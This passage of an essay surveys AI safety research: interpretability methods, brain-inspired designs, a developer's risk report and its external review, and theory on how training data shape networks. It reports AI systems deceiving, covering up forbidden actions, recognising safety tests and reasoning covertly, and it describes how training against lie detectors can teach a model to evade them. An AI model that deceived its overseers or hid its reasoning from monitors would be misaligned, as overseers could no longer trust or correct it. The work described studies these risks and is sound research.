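Even the work on vision lacks its most direct experiment. As of 2024, Mineault and colleagues knew of nobody who had trained a network purely to imitate neural recordings on a large scale and then attacked it. They estimate that predicting 80% of the explainable variation in a neuron's responses to natural images would take about 3 hours of recording in a macaque's primary visual cortex, which is feasible in one session, and 26 hours in a later visual area, which would require several days. Researchers would also need to record how neurons respond to attacked images, which might reveal how the brain resists the attacks.

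*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding to language models three things that Rao and colleagues consider important in the brain: actions, knowledge built from reusable parts, and memory of particular events. A language model can write that an avocado is soft without having pressed one. In the proposed design, one set of networks would choose actions and another would predict the results, so the system could learn what "soft" means by testing it and could reject predictions that violate basic physics.

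They expect this to make AI easier to interpret and less likely to invent facts. The separation could help because people could examine the system's predictions separately from its choice of actions. But training would still determine what both sets of networks contain.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop whose participants considered how to build certifiably safe robots but left the question open. One idea they favour is to copy the layers of the body's control system, in which the spinal cord reacts within milliseconds while the cortex makes long-term plans. A simple lower layer that stopped a robot's arm before it hit someone would be a guard of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, though it wouldn't stop a plan that did harm in some other way.

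## Studying trained networks directly

A robot with brain-like layers of control would still contain networks that nobody can understand. Interpretability researchers try to understand such networks by studying their parameters and their activations, which are the numbers a network's units produce while processing an input.

Engineers can assess an old bridge without its plans by measuring its beams and calculating what they will carry. If researchers could similarly examine a trained network and calculate how it will behave, the network could be safe by design even though training had set its parameters. A less complete understanding would only help them inspect or monitor the network.

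### What a complete account would contain

The original aim of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks, was to split a network into understandable components and describe how they produce its behaviour. This is hard because one layer of a large model produces thousands of numbers at once, and a single number may contribute to many unrelated ideas. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites a layer's activations *h* as a sum:

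*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a pattern from a large learned dictionary, and each *f* is the strength of that pattern. For any one input, nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers name a pattern by looking at the texts that activate it, then work out which patterns strengthen or weaken others.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) traced a mechanism this way in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculator, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. A pattern for "ends in 91" was already active before the model used the calculator, and it influenced the answer more than the pattern for the calculator's result did.

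That explains one answer, but to rely on the model in a hospital, its developers would have to know when it ignores tools in general, including one that reports a patient's allergies. The field's goals listed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* include predicting how models will behave in novel situations and which abilities will arise in training. Researchers have almost fully explained some very small networks, such as those that learned to add on a clock, but no large language model.

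### Two teams change their aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering during 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team now picks problems that directly affect whether AGI goes well and measures its progress by experiment. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda mentions that one of his influences was Anthropic's work on models that recognise when they are being tested, in which simple ways of adjusting a model's activations worked better than complex ones.

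Anthropic's team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the company had urgent uses for partial explanations. For example, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

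Developers can learn some of this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Lindsey worries that this reasoning will become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the new approach will crowd out work aimed at understanding networks. Interpretability is expensive, and if teams compare every project with cheaper methods that don't look inside the model, they will keep only the projects that do better. That would be a loss for anyone who hopes to make networks safe by design. But a complete theory would be of little use if it came after the systems it was meant to make safe had already been built.

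### Translating activations into text

One partial method that has made progress is to turn activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this with two copies of the model they want to study:

1. They record the activations at one layer while the model processes some text.
2. The first copy receives these numbers and writes a description of them.
3. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers.
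4. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that help the second one succeed, and adjusts the second to make its reconstructions more accurate.

They measure success as

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean)

The score rose from about 0.3 to 0.4 after a preliminary stage, in which the copies learned from summaries of text, to 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training, so the descriptions capture most of the variation in the activations. The rest could still matter a lot, since a hidden aim might account for only a tiny part of the variation on most inputs.

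A description can score well without being true, so the researchers looked for other evidence that the descriptions were accurate. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, used the second copy to convert the edited description back into numbers, and pushed the model's activations in that direction. This changed the model's rhyme about half the time.

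The descriptions also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. According to the descriptions, the model persistently treated the user's first language as Russian. This led the researchers to some faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

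In the most worrying case, Opus 4.6 was given a safety test in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It did not, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion of a test. But the description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that description is accurate, the model's good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in a real company. The method rarely raised false alarms in ordinary use. It flagged 2 of 50 coding sessions, both about designing tests.

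The descriptions often contain invented details, which is their main weakness. For example, when the model processed a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several words are more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but this doesn't work for claims about what the model believes.

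Another tool, the J-lens, picks out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations, without using free-form descriptions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved version finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, mostly by discarding noisy measurements.

Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text in some of its monitoring, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The tools can alert investigators to something missing from the model's output, but a reassuring description of its activations doesn't show that the model is harmless.

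### The evidence for low risk

Developers could make a much stronger case that their models are safe if they understood those models well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) instead combines several kinds of evidence to argue that the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low. It argues that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that their known faults should cause little harm, and that severe unknown faults affecting all their behaviour are very unlikely. It also expects monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most of the harm that misaligned models might attempt. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

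METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to the safeguards and to training for good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

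Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions.

A model that can't do much harm is safe for now, whatever its motives, but this protection weakens as models become more capable. The *Risk Report* covers models up to July. By November Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2, which is better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model could use this ability to act covertly.

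### How data shape the network

To prevent faults instead of finding them later, developers would have to know how their choices in training affect what the network learns. The science of deep learning aims to provide this knowledge, and Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that safety depends on it. Most methods for making AI behave well work by changing the training data. The data shape the network's internal structure, and that structure determines what the network does in new conditions. But developers see only the data and what the network does, not the structure in between.

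They base part of their argument on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to explain how systems such as neural networks learn. The theory compares different solutions to the same task. Suppose, for example, that developers train a chatbot to be honest. One solution is to say what is true. A simpler one is to say what the grader expects, which gives the same result on most training examples.

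For each solution, the theory combines the average loss ℓ with a measure of complexity λ, called the local learning coefficient. After *n* examples, the solution with the lower value of

*n*ℓ + λ log *n*

is the more probable one. This is an approximation that holds when *n* is large.

The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each point is a setting of the parameters. A simple solution lies in a broad valley, where many nearby settings work almost equally well. λ measures how fast the area of good settings shrinks as the permitted loss decreases. With one parameter *w* and a loss of *w*², making the permitted loss 10,000 times smaller makes the range of good settings 100 times narrower, and λ is 1/2. With a loss of *w*⁴, the range becomes only 10 times narrower, and λ is 1/4.

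Suppose the honest solution's loss is 0.01 lower per example, but its λ is 10 higher. The table shows each solution's disadvantage relative to the other.

| Training examples | Shortcut's penalty for extra errors | Honest solution's penalty for extra complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 |
| 9,118 | 91 | 91 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 115 |

The honest solution becomes more probable than the shortcut only after about 9,118 examples. The honest solution fits the training data better, but a learner can still settle on the shortcut because it is simpler. In the usual form of goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, several goals fit the training data equally well.

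Compressing a finished model to fit on a phone might have a similar effect. Developers accept slightly worse performance in exchange for a simpler network, which might lose the complicated exceptions that good behaviour requires. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect compression to make the problem worse.

They cite experiments by Liam Carroll and others that fit the theory. Small transformers were trained to predict the next value from several examples of a linear relationship in their input. During training, they first moved towards a general method that worked for new relationships. Later they relied on memorising the relationships in the training data, which gave a lower loss but a higher estimated λ. The general method was simpler and handled new conditions better, so a preference for simplicity can help safety as well as harm it, and developers would have to find out which it does in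 each case.

The theory can't yet do this for a large model. Most of its results concern an ideal Bayesian learner, while real networks learn by gradient descent, which doesn't always find the most probable solution. λ also measures how complex a solution is, not whether it makes the model behave honestly, so someone must already know which solutions to compare. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model's actions affect the data it learns from.

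Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that the understanding that safety requires may be out of reach, but they reply that people once thought the same about the inside of the Sun, which physicists came to understand without visiting it. That is a reason to try, but the Sun stayed much the same while physicists studied it, whereas companies release new kinds of model every few months.

### Networks that are easier to read

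Another approach is to train networks that are easier to understand. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They could then isolate the part responsible for a simple task, such as closing quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In that case, one unit detected quotation marks and another distinguished single marks from double ones. An attention component then copied the kind of mark from the beginning of the quotation to the end.

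This makes readability part of the design, but for a network of a given size, removing more connections made it less capable as well as easier to understand. Larger networks improved the trade-off, but the researchers found it hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the most capable models have many billions.

Ordinary networks may already be simpler than they look. The interpretability company Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of the activations of certain neurons in a language model raised its loss by only 2.9%. It also reported that most neurons have a single recognisable function. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) welcomes these results but asks which texts Goodfire used. An explanation that works on ordinary text may fail on the inputs that matter most for safety: nonsense,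 patterns the model has never seen, and messages written to get round its safety training. The 2.9% figure is also an average, so it could hide neurons that matter only in rare and dangerous situations.

Research on the insides of networks has already influenced how people build them. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the example of induction heads, parts of a transformer that detect a repeated sequence and predict that it will continue as it did before. Their discovery led to better-performing versions of a rival type of network, but this doesn't show that anyone can use such knowledge to make a network safe.

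### Guiding training from the inside

Developers usually train a model, test it, change something and train it again. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* compares this to a control system without feedback, and proposes using interpretability to steer training while it is under way. For example, developers could build a detector that reads the model's activations and estimates how likely it is to be lying. They could then train the model to lower

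task loss + *c* × detector's score

where *c* sets how much the detector matters.

Training a model to lower the detector's score can make it lie less or make it represent its lies in a way the detector misses. Gradient descent will find whichever solution is easier. In the second case, the developers have a model that still lies and a detector that no longer works. Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this kind of training "the most forbidden technique".

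*Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to*… argues that the severity of the problem depends on how easily a model can disguise the relevant activity without harming its own thinking, and on how strongly training rewards the behaviour. A concept that a model needs for almost everything it does would be hard to disguise. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends experiments in this area but acknowledges the fear that AI companies will use the method to make models more capable and break their auditing tools in the process.

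Byrnes agrees with the warning for language models, unless interpretability improves enough to detect every bad thought, which he considers unlikely. But in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he makes an exception for brain-like AI. He believes people already learn this way. Someone can feel bad because they believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward function must respond to particular activity in a world model that the brain learned from scratch.

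His explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. Beliefs change when predictions fail, while desires change in response to rewards. If a detector finds that a brain-like AI is planning to deceive someone, and the reward function penalises the plan, the AI learns to want that plan less. The penalty doesn't directly alter the beliefs that the detector reads, so it doesn't directly train the AI to disguise them. In a language model, by contrast, the same training can change both what the model tends to do and how it represents what it is doing.

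A few days later, Byrnes added a correction. The AI might already have two deceptive plans, only one of which the detector recognises. If it happens to try the other, it avoids the penalty and learns to use that plan more often. The penalty can therefore select for undetectable plans, even though it doesn't create them. This could matter a lot over millions of decisions, which would give the AI many chances to stumble on such a plan. Byrnes calls the approach only "not-obviously-doomed".

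A reader suggested copying the separation in an ordinary network by letting the detector's penalty change only the parameters responsible for desires. The same reader noted that such parameters may not exist, and that nobody knows how to create them without making the network less competitive. Another reader described a method that leaves the network's weights unchanged. An automatic process rewrites the model's written instructions to improve its performance, and researchers then read them to see what the model has learned to do and delete anything harmful. Nobody penalises harmful instructions during the rewriting, so the process creates no pressure to hide them. The method works only as long as the instructions mean the same to the model as to people.

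### What would count as success

When Anthropic's researchers traced the Russian answers to faulty data, they started with the fault and worked backwards. A science that could support safe design would also work forwards. Researchers could test it as follows:

1. Choose a change in conditions, such as moving from questions whose answers a grader can check to questions whose answers nobody can check.
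2. Before training begins, use the data and training method to predict how often the model will lie after the change.
3. Train several models from different random starting values and measure how often they lie.
4. Change the data in a way that should reduce lying by a predicted amount, and train again.

The researchers would need questions whose answers they knew but the model believed nobody could check. Their predictions would also have to beat a simple guess, such as assuming that the model will lie as often as it did before. testingthewaters similarly proposes that an explanation of a single answer should be more informative than just reading the prompt.

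In an early success of this kind, Thomas McCoy predicted that language models would count better when the answer was a common number, but he predicted only the direction of the error. To design a safe system, developers would also need to predict its size, including in kinds of models they had not studied.

Nobody could safely run this test on a powerful AI with a real chance to seize control. Researchers would instead have to confirm their theory under milder changes and then show that the same mechanism would still determine the AI's behaviour if it had that chance.
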